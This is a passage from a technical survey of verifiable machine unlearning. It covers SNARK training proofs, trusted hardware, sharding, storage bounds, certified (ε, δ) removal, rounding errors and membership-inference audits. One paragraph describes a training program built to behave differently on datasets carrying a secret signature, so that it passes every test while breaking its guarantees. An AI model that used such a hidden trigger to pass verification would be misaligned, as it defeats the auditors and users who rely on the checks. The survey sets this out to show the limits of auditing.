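5. **Later updates.** The deleted list can only grow, and every later training proof must again show that the lists don't overlap. The provider therefore can't put the record back.

The list of deleted records is a hash chain. To prove to a person that their record is third on a list of five, the provider sends them the chain's hash after the second record, along with the hashes of the fourth and fifth records. The person adds their own record to the chain, then the two later hashes, and compares the result with the published hash. This takes less than a second.

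Somebody has to check every later update, or the provider could reintroduce the deleted record in an unchecked one. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this to a majority of honest users or to an auditor the users trust. They prove that a provider who passes all the checks and still returns a deleted record to the training list must have forged a SNARK or found two inputs with the same hash.

The protocol accepts any unlearning program, including an inexact one. Amnesiac unlearning, for example, saves the changes that each record made to the weights during training and subtracts them on request. The record's influence on later changes remains. A proof that the provider ran this program is as valid as a proof of retraining, so the provider has to name the program in the certificate.

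### Proving times for small models

Eisenhofer and colleagues timed the training proof for three passes over 100 synthetic records of ten numbers each. The weight counts in the table include one constant for each unit.

| Model | Weights | Constraints | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 11 | 8.1 million | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 11 | 9.0 million | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
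| Neural network, 2 hidden units | 25 | 21.9 million | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Neural network, 4 hidden units | 49 | 42.0 million | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

An ordinary computer trains any of these models in well under a second. For linear regression, proving the deletion of ten records took 4 minutes 58 seconds with retraining, 2 minutes 18 seconds with amnesiac unlearning, and 53 seconds with gradient ascent on the deleted records. The two faster methods are only approximate.

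Checking is slow here because Eisenhofer and colleagues chose a version of their proof system in which the verifier's work grows with the size of the computation. Another version cuts checking to less than one second, but it raises the proving time for training to about 34 minutes and requires about eight minutes of preparation by each user.

### Proofs of training for larger models

Other researchers have worked on proofs of training without a deletion protocol. Garg and colleagues published a system for logistic regression in 2023. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues introduced Kaizen, which handles deep networks, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues introduced ZKAudit, which also lets an auditor ask questions about the hidden data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the resources that all three require.

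In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved training steps for models with up to 13 billion weights. They reached this size by using LoRA, which takes less computation than training all the weights because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that the model adds to them. Each proof covered a single training step on one example.

| System | Model | Weights | What one proof covers | Proving time | Checking time | Size |
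|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | Whole run | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments | 30 s | 350 MB |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | One step | 328 s | 6 ms | 9 kB |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | One step | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 130 ms | 1.6 MB |
| zkLoRA | OPT-13B | 13 billion | One LoRA step, one example | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | 3.7 s | 233 MB of commitments |

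At 882 seconds per step, Kaizen would need 102 days to prove 10,000 steps. For the smallest model that Liao and colleagues tested, with 3 billion weights, generating the proof and commitments took 278 seconds per example. Abdullah X's Llama run used 20,000 examples, counting repeats, and replaying it took 29 minutes. Proving that many single-example steps at 278 seconds each would take 64 days on one GPU. These times support the claim in *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (2025) that proving even moderate-scale training is orders of magnitude more demanding than proving a single use of a model.

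SNARKs avoid the rounding problem because they work with whole numbers, and sums of whole numbers don't depend on their order. But the provider must then train in whole-number arithmetic too, or prove a statement about a rounded copy of its model. Another drawback, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, is that the verifier has to know the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

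Liang and colleagues avoid the computation that training proofs require by having the provider prove how well a finished model predicts certain texts. The provider first commits to the model, and an auditor then chooses the texts. They estimate that proving would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, based on adding up separately measured parts of the computation. The proving time doesn't depend on the length of training, but the proof contains no information about which data the provider used. It can show that an outside test of a deleted record was run on one particular file of weights.

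### Choosing the batches

A provider can prove that it trained a model correctly and still choose which records go into each batch. It could therefore search for substitute batches that reproduce the deleted record's effect. If one of 1,024 records is deleted and each batch holds ten, the provider has about 3 × 10²³ batches to choose from. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent this search.

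The proposed remedy is a verifiable random function, which turns a secret key and an input into a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct. Once the provider has fixed the key, it can't choose the result. If these numbers determine the batches, each pass has only 103 of them, and the provider can't change any.

Choosing batches at random doesn't help against near-copies of the deleted record that remain in the training data, since the provider will train on those anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest proving, for each record in a batch, whether its gradient is close to the deleted record's. They leave open what should happen to the flagged records, which may belong to other people who want them used.

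Wang and colleagues also simplify deletion. The provider commits to the dataset once and multiplies every record's contribution by a hidden bit, 1 for "keep" and 0 for "delete". Each new list of bits is the logical AND of the old list and the new requests, so a 0 can never become a 1. The commitment hides how many records the provider has deleted and which ones.

### Checking the end point instead of the path

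For some models the verifier doesn't need the training steps at all. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, use the fact that a strongly convex objective has a single lowest point. If its curvature is at least λ everywhere and the gradient at the provider's weights has length at most Δ, then the weights are at most

Δ / λ

from the lowest point, however the provider found them. A model retrained to the same standard is also that close, so the two are at most 2Δ/λ apart. The provider then adds random noise large enough to mask this distance. This gives a form of approximate unlearning with a proved bound.

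In one deletion protocol, the provider commits to all its training data before it learns which records to delete. Afterwards, it proves that the gradient on the retain set is small and that it drew the noise correctly. The verifier must check one gradient for each retained record, even if training took many passes.

They timed a closely related proof of differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the released model. For logistic regression on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the proof took about three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the previous method. The previous method checked about 225,000 gradients (4,096 × 55), while the new one checks 60,000. Training took less than 20 seconds. The version they timed convinces only the verifier who takes part, but the design also allows proofs that anyone can check.

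The method doesn't work for whole neural networks because their error surfaces have many low points. A provider could use it for the last layer of a network if it keeps the other layers fixed.

Bell and colleagues also show why a verifier can't rely on testing the provider's training program by sending it datasets and examining the models that come back. The provider can make the program behave differently on datasets that contain a valid digital signature. No tester can feasibly produce such a dataset without the secret signing key, so the program can pass every test and still violate every guarantee on signed datasets.

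### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor runs a program there and signs a statement of which program ran and what it output. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that such a signature could replace the SNARK in their protocol, and that Weng and colleagues had already built a deletion system on SGX, Intel's version of the protected area.

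Trusted hardware avoids the heavy computation that SNARKs require, because the processor just runs the training program. The verifier has to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of a mathematical assumption. Eisenhofer and colleagues also list limited memory, poor GPU support, and side channels, which leak information through such things as timing, as drawbacks. Nvidia has since eased the GPU problem by adding a protected mode to its data-centre GPUs, beginning with the H100. The hardware's signature still covers only the data the provider supplied.

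### Systems built for cheap deletion

A provider can reduce the work of both deletion and proof by planning for them. SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, combines the predictions of models trained on separate shards of the data. Within a shard, the provider adds the data slice by slice and saves the model after each one. To delete a record, the provider retrains only that shard's model, starting from the version saved before the record's slice was added. Wang and colleagues point out that the provider then needs to prove the training of only the affected shard.

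As with replay, sharding saves less retraining as scattered deletion requests accumulate. If a provider trains one model on each of 20 shards and receives 20 requests to delete random records, it must retrain about 13 of the models on average. After 100 requests, it must retrain nearly all of them. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, and the provider has to run all 20 for every prediction.

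Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*, keep user data out of the weights by putting examples in a language model's prompt instead of training on them. Deleting an example from the prompt removes it completely, unless it also influenced which other examples the provider selected. They select examples with a clustering method that rounds its results, so that removing one record seldom changes the clusters. When it does, the provider repeats the clustering. A verifier can check this selection without training a model.

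The reported accuracy is similar to that of fine-tuning. The computation shifts to inference, because the model has to process the examples with every query. The method also can't delete any of the data used to train the underlying model.

### How much a provider must store

All these systems keep the retained data or something almost as large. Some models don't allow exact deletion without storing that much. If the earlier threshold classifier has the positive examples 3, 4 and 20, deleting 3 exactly must move the threshold to 4, and then deleting 4 must move it to 20. Anyone with the provider's stored information could simulate these deletions and recover the whole dataset.

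The stored information must therefore be different for every possible dataset. For 1,000 examples drawn from a million possible values, that takes at least

log₂ (number of possible datasets) ≈ 11,400 bits,

while the threshold itself takes 20.

Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* that the storage requirement can be just as large when the provider only has to say whether any rule from a given family fits all the examples that remain after a deletion. They constructed a family that is simple by the standard measures of how hard rules are to learn, but for which a provider that supports arbitrary deletions must store a number of bits proportional to the size of the original dataset.

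The general lower bound on storage is the family's eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest list of inputs on which the earlier answers can still leave each new one undetermined. Storage can be lower if each person keeps a short "ticket" and returns it with the deletion request.

### Copies, older models and undeclared data

The proofs cover only the records the provider declared. In the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues, a record's hash includes its owner's identifier. If the provider resubmits a deleted photograph under an invented user's name, the hash is new and every check succeeds. Eisenhofer and colleagues left this case out of scope in a 2022 version of their paper because an honest user may really have the same photograph. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), ZKAudit lets auditors request the result of any function of the committed data, so an auditor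 could at least look for copies.

Abdullah X's replay shows that the deleted rows are missing from the data used for the replay, but copies may still exist in backups and caches. The old checkpoints also remain, and some were influenced by the deleted rows. A provider could even complete the whole protocol and keep answering users with the old model. To rule that out, the provider would need to prove that each answer came from the model with the latest published hash.

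Models that the provider derived before the deletion raise a similar problem. Suppose the provider trains a smaller model on the outputs of a large one in March and deletes a record from the large one in June. The proof covers the large model's history, but the small model may still reproduce the record. A certificate would have to list every derived model, but only the provider knows which ones exist.

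The declared dataset may also have been incomplete from the start. If the proofs begin with agreed starting weights and cover every update, no undeclared record can have entered the model through that training. But zkLoRA's proofs, like Abdullah X's replays, begin with a model that someone else had already trained on other data. If that data included the person's record too, deleting the record from the later training does not remove its influence on the starting model.

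People whose data the provider collected from the web are in the weakest position because they never submitted a record and so have no evidence that it was ever on the training list. The provider can truthfully prove that their record is not on the list now, whether it deleted the record or trained on it without listing it.

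## Certificates of approximate removal

Certified removal puts a proven limit on how far the distribution of unlearned models can be from that of retrained models. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) defined it in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* and gave a method that achieves it for linear classifiers.

### What ε and δ allow

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, state the definition in a form that covers several earlier ones. Let U be the model that the unlearning procedure produces, and let A be the model from a reference procedure that never receives the forget set. The procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every dataset, every forget set and every set S of possible models,

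P(U is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(A is in S) + δ, and

P(A is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(U is in S) + δ.

If ε and δ are both 0, this is exact unlearning.

For ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. If 1% of reference models would complete a certain private sentence, then between about 0.37% and 2.72% of unlearned models would, give or take δ. The same limit applies to any test of the model. If we ignore δ, an observer who initially thinks U and A equally likely can become at most 73% sure that the model came from U. That maximum is 52% for ε = 0.1 and 99.3% for ε = 5.

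Both inequalities are necessary. In the earlier coin example, retraining gave 50.0 or 49.8 with equal probability, and a faulty procedure always published 50.0. The faulty procedure satisfies the first inequality with e^ε = 2 and δ = 0, because it gives 50.0 only twice as often as retraining does. It fails the second, because retraining gives 49.8 half the time and the procedure never does.

The δ allows for rare failures of any size. Suppose a provider publishes the old model unchanged with probability 0.00001 and otherwise retrains. This procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001.

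### Hiding the difference with noise

Most certified methods have two parts. A proof limits the distance between the model the provider has and the model it would have after retraining, and the provider then adds enough random noise to hide that distance. For normally distributed (Gaussian) noise and ε below 1, a standard deviation of

distance × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

is enough.

Take the average of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Removing one number changes the average by at most 0.001. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise needs a standard deviation of

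0.001 × √(2 ln 125,000) / 0.5 ≈ 0.0097.

The old and new averages are now the centres of two wide bell curves that almost coincide. One curve is more than e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as high as the other only at values more than 4.7 standard deviations from its own centre, which occur in fewer than one in a million draws of the noise. The provider can therefore add the noise to the old average and publish the result without subtracting anything.

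The retrained average gets the same noise. Without it, retraining would always produce one exact number, which the noisy procedure would almost never produce, and the second inequality would fail. Koloskova and colleagues note that some definitions compare the unlearned model with an ordinary retrained model, while others, including their own main version, compare it with a retrained model that has also gone through the unlearning procedure with nothing to delete. A certificate has to specify which retrained model it uses as the reference, because a provider may never publish one with the added noise.

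The noise in this example is tolerable because an average of 1,000 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 already has a sampling error of about 0.009. But 100 deletions can move the average by 0.1, and hiding that takes noise of 0.97, which makes the result useless. The provider then has to move the average closer to the retrained one before adding noise, so that less distance remains to hide. Every weight also gets its own noise, so the total length of the noise grows in proportion to √d for a model with d weights.

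Differential privacy requires no work at deletion time because the original training adds enough noise to hide every record. The noise has to hide all the records anyone might later delete, so differential privacy usually needs far more of it than methods that do work at deletion time. If a training program guarantees ε for one record, it guarantees only kε for k records.

A certificate with a large ε can guarantee very little, as a procedure from *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, by Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), shows. Suppose a provider uses it to publish a single average, with ε = 10 and δ = 0. If there is nothing to delete, the provider publishes a number very close to the true average (within about 7% of the largest shift that a deletion can cause) with probability 99.93%, and otherwise a random number from a wider range around it. After a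 deletion request, it publishes a number equally close to the *old* average with probability 99.93%, and otherwise a random number from the wider range around the new one. That wider range always includes the old average, so the reference procedure could also publish a number there, about 22,000 times less often. The procedure is certified because ε = 10 allows a ratio of up to e¹⁰, which is about 22,000. Regehr and colleagues designed it this way for accuracy, because the old average uses more data.

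### Models with a single lowest point

The distance is easiest to bound for strongly convex objectives, whose error surface is a bowl. The method of Guo and colleagues covers linear models, such as logistic regression, that train with a convex error and a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Removing m of n records moves the bottom of such a bowl by at most

2Lm / (μ(n − m)),

where L limits how steep the error of any one record can be and μ is the minimum curvature. The penalty supplies the curvature, so the provider knows μ without having to measure anything.

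A Newton step brings the weights much closer to the retrained ones. The provider measures the slope and curvature of the retained records' error at the old weights, then moves them to the lowest point of the parabola with that slope and curvature. In the first averaging example, the old average was 50 and the correct new one was 49.9. With the error ½(w − x)², the slope at 50 is 0.1 and the curvature is 1, so the step gives exactly the correct new average, 50 − 0.1 = 49.9.

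For other errors, the step misses slightly. Sekhari and colleagues (2021), whose algorithm Regehr and colleagues reanalyse, showed that the miss grows with (m/n)² instead of m/n, provided that the curvature changes slowly from place to place. Ignoring constants, removing one record in 1,000 then gives a miss of a millionth instead of a thousandth, and the noise shrinks accordingly. The drawback is that the curvature of a model with d weights is a table of d² numbers, which means a trillion entries for a million weights.

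### Neural networks

The error surface of a neural network has many low points. Removing a record can lead training towards a different one, and no general formula limits how far away it is. Koloskova and colleagues review earlier certified methods that handle this by making assumptions about the surface. All of them require it to be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a limited rate, and most require a value for that limit. ReLU networks don't meet this condition because their surfaces have creases. One method, Rewind-to-Delete, also adds noise that grows exponentially with the limit. Another requires the value of the smallest curvature at the best possible model.

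Koloskova and colleagues assume nothing about the error surface. Their provider enforces the limits itself:

1. It scales the old weights down, if necessary, to a total length of at most C₀. Any two possible starting models are then at most 2C₀ apart.
2. It takes a training step on a batch from the retain set, after cutting the gradient to a length of at most C₁, and adds fresh Gaussian noise to every weight. It can also shrink the weights a little at each step.
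3. After enough noisy steps, it continues with ordinary training on the retain set. This cannot weaken the guarantee, because it doesn't use the forget set.

The proof compares two runs on the same retained data, one that starts from the old model and one that starts from a model trained without the forget set. The cut gradients limit how far each step can push the two runs apart, and the noise in each step hides part of the distance between them. Without the shrinking, T steps at learning rate γ need noise of variance

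9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

in each step. More steps spread the work of hiding the starting distance, but each step also adds a possible difference of its own. The two effects balance at T = C₀/(γC₁). A variant cuts the length of the weights instead of the gradients at every step, and each step then multiplies δ by a fixed factor below 1.

They tested both versions with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, deleting a random 10% of the data. The networks were small, with about 4,000 weights for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The table shows how many passes over the CIFAR-10 data each method needed to reach a given accuracy. "One-off noise" means adding all the noise at once and then fine-tuning.

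| Accuracy | Retraining | One-off noise | Cut gradients | Cut weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 35% | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 45% | 23 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving is largest at accuracies too low for a product, and falls to about a fifth at 50% accuracy. In a more realistic test, they added a three-layer network on top of a ResNet-18 image network already trained on public photographs, and deleted data only from the new layers. Their method reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in nine passes, 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it took 32 passes to reach 60%, compared with 34 for retraining. Differentially private training never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100 within 50 passes, even with ε = 50, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

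The lack of assumptions means that, at ε = 1, the method can carry over very little of what the old model had learned, including what it learned from the retain set. The proof uses nothing about the starting weights except their length, so it would apply equally well if one run started from the old model and the other from weights that are all zero. Any outcome after the noisy steps, such as reaching 40% accuracy within ten passes, is therefore at most 2.72 times as likely from the old model as from zeros, plus δ. If training from the old model nearly always reaches that accuracy, training from zeros must reach it at least 37% of the time.

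Koloskova and colleagues attribute the quick recovery during fine-tuning to useful information that survives the noise. This is doubtful for the CIFAR-10 run they plot, because each of its 30 noisy steps halved the weights, leaving about a billionth of their original values. Part of the speedup may come from the noise being a good starting point for training. A run that started from zero weights and added the same noise would show how much.

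They say the number of weights is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. Their networks are several orders of magnitude smaller than current language models.

### How much computing removal takes

Van Waerebeke and colleagues measure the cost of unlearning as a fraction of the cost of retraining, both counted in single-record gradients. They find three regimes, which depend on four quantities:

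- r, the share of the data to be deleted;
- d, the number of weights;
- κ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, the factor that multiplied the distance in the averaging example;
- e, the error the provider will accept above the lowest possible, as a fraction of the worst-case error of an untrained model.

For small r, the results are roughly these:

| Regime | Condition or bound | Cost of unlearning |
|---|---|---|
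| Trivial | e ≥ r(r + κ√d) | No gradients, noise is enough |
| Efficient | e well above r²(1 + dκ²) | At most a constant times r²(1 + dκ²)/e of retraining |
| Inefficient | e below a constant times r²(1 + κ²) | At least a constant fraction of retraining |

Suppose a provider deletes one record in 1,000 from a model with 100 weights, and κ is 9.7, as in the averaging example. If the provider can accept an error of about 0.1, adding noise is enough. At an error of 0.05, unlearning takes about a fifth of the computation of retraining, up to a constant factor. Below about 0.0001, again up to a constant factor, no method in the class the lower bound covers can save more than a fixed fraction of that computation. Between 0.0001 and 0.01, neither bound determines whether a method can save more, because the upper bound contains a factor of d that the lower bound lacks.

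For exact unlearning κ is infinite, so the inefficient regime covers every useful accuracy. This is consistent with the savings from sharding, because the bounds apply only when the objective is strongly convex, the provider starts from the exact minimizer of the original objective, and the unlearning method sees gradients from the retain set only. Splitting the data into shards before training changes the training program, so the bounds don't cover it. Where they do apply, they hold without any conjecture, unlike Srivastava's time limit for approximate unlearning, which assumes the ETH.

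The kind of record matters as well as the number. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between deleting typical records and deleting outliers. For typical records and a strongly convex objective, gradient descent followed by noise can delete a number of records proportional to n√α, where n is the size of the training set, while keeping the expected error within α, regardless of the number of weights, d. For α = 0.01, that is about a tenth of the data, up to a constant factor. Differentially private training with no later update allows n√(αε/d) deletions, which is about a thousandth of the data for the same α, ε = 1 and 10,000 weights.

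A single outlier can make unlearning slower than retraining. If 999 numbers lie between 0 and 1 and the last one is a million, the average is about 1,000. After somebody deletes the million, the old average is a much worse starting point than zero. An attacker could submit such records to make later deletions slow. Allouah and colleagues propose training robustly from the start. At each step and for each weight, the program ignores the largest and smallest gradients and averages the rest, so no outlier can move the model far. In their test on linear regression with 1,000 records, unlearning was up to ten times slower after ordinary training than after robust training.

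The bounds of Van Waerebeke and colleagues don't cover Newton-type methods, which use curvature. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, analyse one for linear models such as logistic regression. A plain Newton step can overshoot badly when the old and retrained weights are far apart, so they add an extra curvature term that is large where the loss is steep and shrinks as the weights approach its minimum. The number of steps then depends only logarithmically on ε, δ and the required accuracy, so each tenfold increase in accuracy adds a fixed number of steps. It depends mainly on the share of data deleted, the strength of the penalty on the weights, and how badly the old model predicts the deleted records. Records that the model predicts well take few steps to remove, because deleting them barely moves the minimum of the loss.

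Their noise also varies by direction, from small where the retained data determine the weights precisely to large where the data barely constrain them. Each step still requires a full pass over the retained data, as well as the table of d² curvatures.

More computing cannot buy better accuracy than retraining offers, at least not at a meaningful ε. Regehr and colleagues prove that for smooth, strongly convex objectives the lowest achievable error after deleting up to m of n records is, apart from constants,

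1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

Retraining achieves the same expression without the last factor. For 100 weights and ε = 1, that factor is 0.98, so approximate removal gains almost nothing over retraining. It starts to gain when ε is comparable to the number of weights, but a procedure can then satisfy the guarantee while nearly always publishing a model close to the old one.

### Why hardness does not rule out these theorems

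Deciding whether an arbitrary procedure is (ε, δ)-certified is still coNP-hard, but the earlier program, which publishes the old model if 300 random bits satisfy a formula, no longer proves it. If the formula has a single solution, the program publishes the old model with probability 2^-300, so it satisfies the definition with δ = 0.00001.

However, the definition covers every dataset, so a provider can take the formula's inputs from the data instead of the random bits. Its program could read the yes-or-no labels of the first 300 records as an assignment, publish the old model if that assignment satisfies the formula, and retrain otherwise. If the formula has no solution, the program always retrains. If it has one, the program deletes nothing on some datasets, which breaks the guarantee whenever the old model is clearly distinguishable from a retrained one. A general test for certified removal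 would therefore also recognise unsolvable formulas.

The theorems about noise apply to one procedure, which Koloskova and colleagues designed to make a proof possible, and they don't solve this general problem. Clipping the gradients and adding noise limits how much two runs can differ. A few pages of argument then cover all datasets, forget sets and networks, so nobody has to run a search for each new model.

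The verifier must still establish that the provider ran this procedure with the stated lengths, noise and number of steps, and that the theorem's assumptions hold. The first task is a procedure check. The difficulty of the second depends on the assumption. A limit on gradient length is easy to verify because a line in the program enforces it. A limit on how fast the slope of a network's error can change is much harder, since it must hold for every possible setting of the weights, and nobody knows how to verify a useful one for a large network. A method that doesn't need such assumptions therefore has a practical advantage, even if its savings are modest.

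The weights themselves don't help with either part. Gaussian noise can produce any set of weights, so no single set can prove or refute the certificate.

A certificate also depends on its proof being correct. Regehr and colleagues found an error in the original version of Allouah and colleagues' paper. One step assumed that the slope of the error on the whole population is zero at the point where the error on the training sample is lowest, but the two errors are generally lowest at different points. Both groups have since published corrected versions. The mistake affected the promised accuracy, not the removal guarantee, but the paper had passed review at a leading conference.

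### From the theorem to the running program

The theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine the consequences in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*. Finite precision can break the guarantees of differential privacy, a known problem that they trace to a 2012 paper by Mironov. Certified removal by noise relies on the same mathematics. In theory the noise can turn any average into any result, but a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so some final digits may be reachable from one average and not from the other.

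Their own work concerns rounding errors that build up over many deletions. They study a frozen network with a final layer trained by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. The layer's weights θ solve Hθ = B, where B is a sum over the retained records and H is another such sum plus the penalty term. To delete a record, the provider subtracts that record's terms from both sums and solves the equation again.

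This is the same as retraining in exact arithmetic, but it may not be in the common 32-bit floating-point format. Suppose two records contribute 16,777,216 and 1 to a sum. The format cannot represent 16,777,217, so the computer stores 16,777,216. When the provider deletes the first record, the stored sum becomes 0, when it should be 1. A program that checks whether the new weights solve the stored equation will find no error, because the equation itself contains the wrong sum.

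Zhao and colleagues therefore compare each model with the true retrained solution before the provider releases it, without computing that solution. One weight is enough to show the idea. Let H = 4 and B = 10, so the correct weight is 2.5, and suppose the provider's weight is 2.4. The checker has a rough inverse of H, say 0.24 instead of 0.25. It computes how far the provider's weight misses the equation, 10 − 4 × 2.4 = 0.4, and multiplies by the rough inverse to get 0.096. The inverse itself is off by 1 − 0.24 × 4 = 0.04. The distance to the correct weight is then at most

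0.096 / (1 − 0.04) = 0.1.

For a model with many weights, the same calculation uses matrices. The checker also keeps upper limits on how far the stored sums may have drifted from the true ones, and rounds every step so as not to underestimate the distance. If it can't confirm that the distance is within the tolerance, the provider has to repair or withhold the model. The provider can also use the confirmed distance to calculate how much noise to add.

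On outputs designed to stress the checks, verifying only the stored equation approved nearly all the models that were too far from a retrained model, while the new check approved none of them. With 32-bit sums, however, the new check also failed to confirm some acceptable models. The fast version, which updates its evidence after each deletion, initially confirmed only 4,838 of 7,293, while recomputing the evidence for each release confirmed 99.97%. With 64-bit sums, both versions confirmed all of them. For a layer with 3,073 inputs on top of a Llama model with 3 billion weights, each check took about 1.1 seconds with the fast version and 2.6 seconds with recomputed evidence.

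They also applied their checks to four published unlearning methods without changing the methods themselves:

- The Newton method of Guo and colleagues allows a certain total error before the provider must retrain. Once the check accounted for rounding, the point of retraining moved by up to four requests, in some cases to an earlier one.
- For a second Newton method, checking the finished model directly gave a limit on its error that was typically 2.28 times tighter than the one obtained by adding up the method's separate bounds.
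- All 15 certificates tested for ScaleGUN, a method for data in the form of graphs, remained valid.
- The outputs of CEU, another graph method, did not meet the tolerance set in advance. Their median distance from the retrained weights was 8.9%, and the check could guarantee 14.1%.

The number format in which a provider publishes a model can rule out a certificate. At the tolerance Zhao and colleagues set, no weights in the 16-bit format bfloat16 were close enough to the retrained solution, whatever method produced them. The other common 16-bit format, float16, keeps three more binary digits of each number and could meet the tolerance. Developers often use bfloat16 for language models, so a provider might carry out a deletion correctly and then lose the certificate by saving the model in that format.

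The fast version works only for final layers of moderate size, because the number of entries in the inverse of H is the square of the number of inputs. Zhao and colleagues also designed the check for a provider that wants to find its own mistakes. An outside verifier would still need evidence that the provider ran it on the right data and published the model that passed.

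## Experiments that audit models from outside

A verifier who gets neither the training record nor a cryptographic proof can still experiment on the model. The usual experiment is membership inference, a statistical test that uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given example was in its training data. The verifier can aim queries at the forget set, and so can find a memorized example that random prompts would almost certainly miss. Tu, Hu and Ma (2025), in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, call membership inference one of the most common ways to evaluate unlearning algorithms and address several pitfalls in the scores computed from it.

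### From wrong guesses to a lower bound on ε

Models are usually more confident about records they trained on. To measure this for one record, a verifier trains some models with the record and some without it, and notes the probability p each gives to its correct label. LiRA, a widely used test that Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, converts p to ln(p/(1−p)), which spreads out the values close to 1. A probability of 0.9 becomes 2.2, and 0.99 becomes 4.6. The test then fits a bell curve to each group of scores and checks under which curve the audited model's score is more likely. If the models with the record average 4.6, the others average 2.2 and the spreads are equal, a score of 4 suggests that the audited model trained on the record.

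To audit a deletion procedure, the verifier compares unlearned models with retrained ones instead. Let FP be the share of retrained models that the test mistakes for unlearned ones, and FN the share of unlearned models that it mistakes for retrained ones. Certified removal limits how different the probability of any set of models can be under the two procedures. Applying that limit to the set of models that the test calls "unlearned" gives 1 − FN ≤ e^ε · FP + δ, and therefore

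ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FN) / FP).

Exchanging FP and FN gives a second bound, and the verifier can use the larger of the two.

Suppose a provider claims ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. A verifier tests 1,000 unlearned and 1,000 retrained models, and mistakes 400 of the unlearned models for retrained ones and 50 of the retrained models for unlearned ones. These error rates imply that ε is at least ln(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5. Allowing for chance at 95% confidence, the true error rates could be as high as 43% and 6.5%, which lowers the bound to about 2.2. This is still above 1, so the verifier can reject the provider's claim at that confidence level.

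If the test had done no better than guessing, the bound would have been 0, but a weak test gives that result for any procedure, even one that deletes nothing. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) states that a procedure meets the definition if and only if the limits on error rates hold for every dataset, every forget set and every possible test. An audit can therefore refute a claim of deletion but cannot prove one, however many tests fail.

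*New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) describes a method for auditors who can't see a model's internals or its training data. The method looks for statistically significant evidence that two sets of observations come from different distributions. If it finds none, the distributions may be equal, or the auditor may have collected too few observations.

The number of models also limits how large a bound the verifier can prove. If the test makes no mistakes on n models of each type, each true error rate could still be as high as about 3.7/n, so the bound is about ln(n/3.7). With 1,000 models of each type, the bound is about 5.6. Refuting a claim of ε = 20 would take about 1.8 billion models of each type.

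### Guessing which data the procedure deleted

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, get more evidence from each run by asking the auditor many questions about one model:

1. The auditor divides the candidate forget data into m batches and picks half of them at random.
2. It trains a model on the retain set and the chosen half, then runs the unlearning procedure to delete that half. The model never trains on the other half.
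3. Looking only at the unlearned model, it guesses which batches the procedure deleted and which the model never saw. It may abstain on some of them.
4. It repeats this and converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

Retraining would give the same distribution of models whichever half the auditor had picked, because the retain set doesn't change. If each unlearned model's distribution is within ε of that one, any two are within 2ε of each other. With six batches there are 20 ways to pick half. The probability p of naming the right one is then at most e^(2ε)/(e^(2ε) + 19), which means that

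ε ≥ ½ ln(19p / (1 − p)).

An auditor who guesses right half the time, instead of one time in 20, has shown that ε is at least about 1.5, before allowing for chance. With 4,500 batches, there are more than 10¹³⁵² ways to pick half, so correct guesses can support much larger bounds.

The auditor must be able to run the provider's training and unlearning programs as often as it likes on data it chooses, and it knows the starting weights and the data order. The audit therefore partly checks the distribution of the procedure's outputs, but it provides no evidence that a provider ran the procedure for a particular person.

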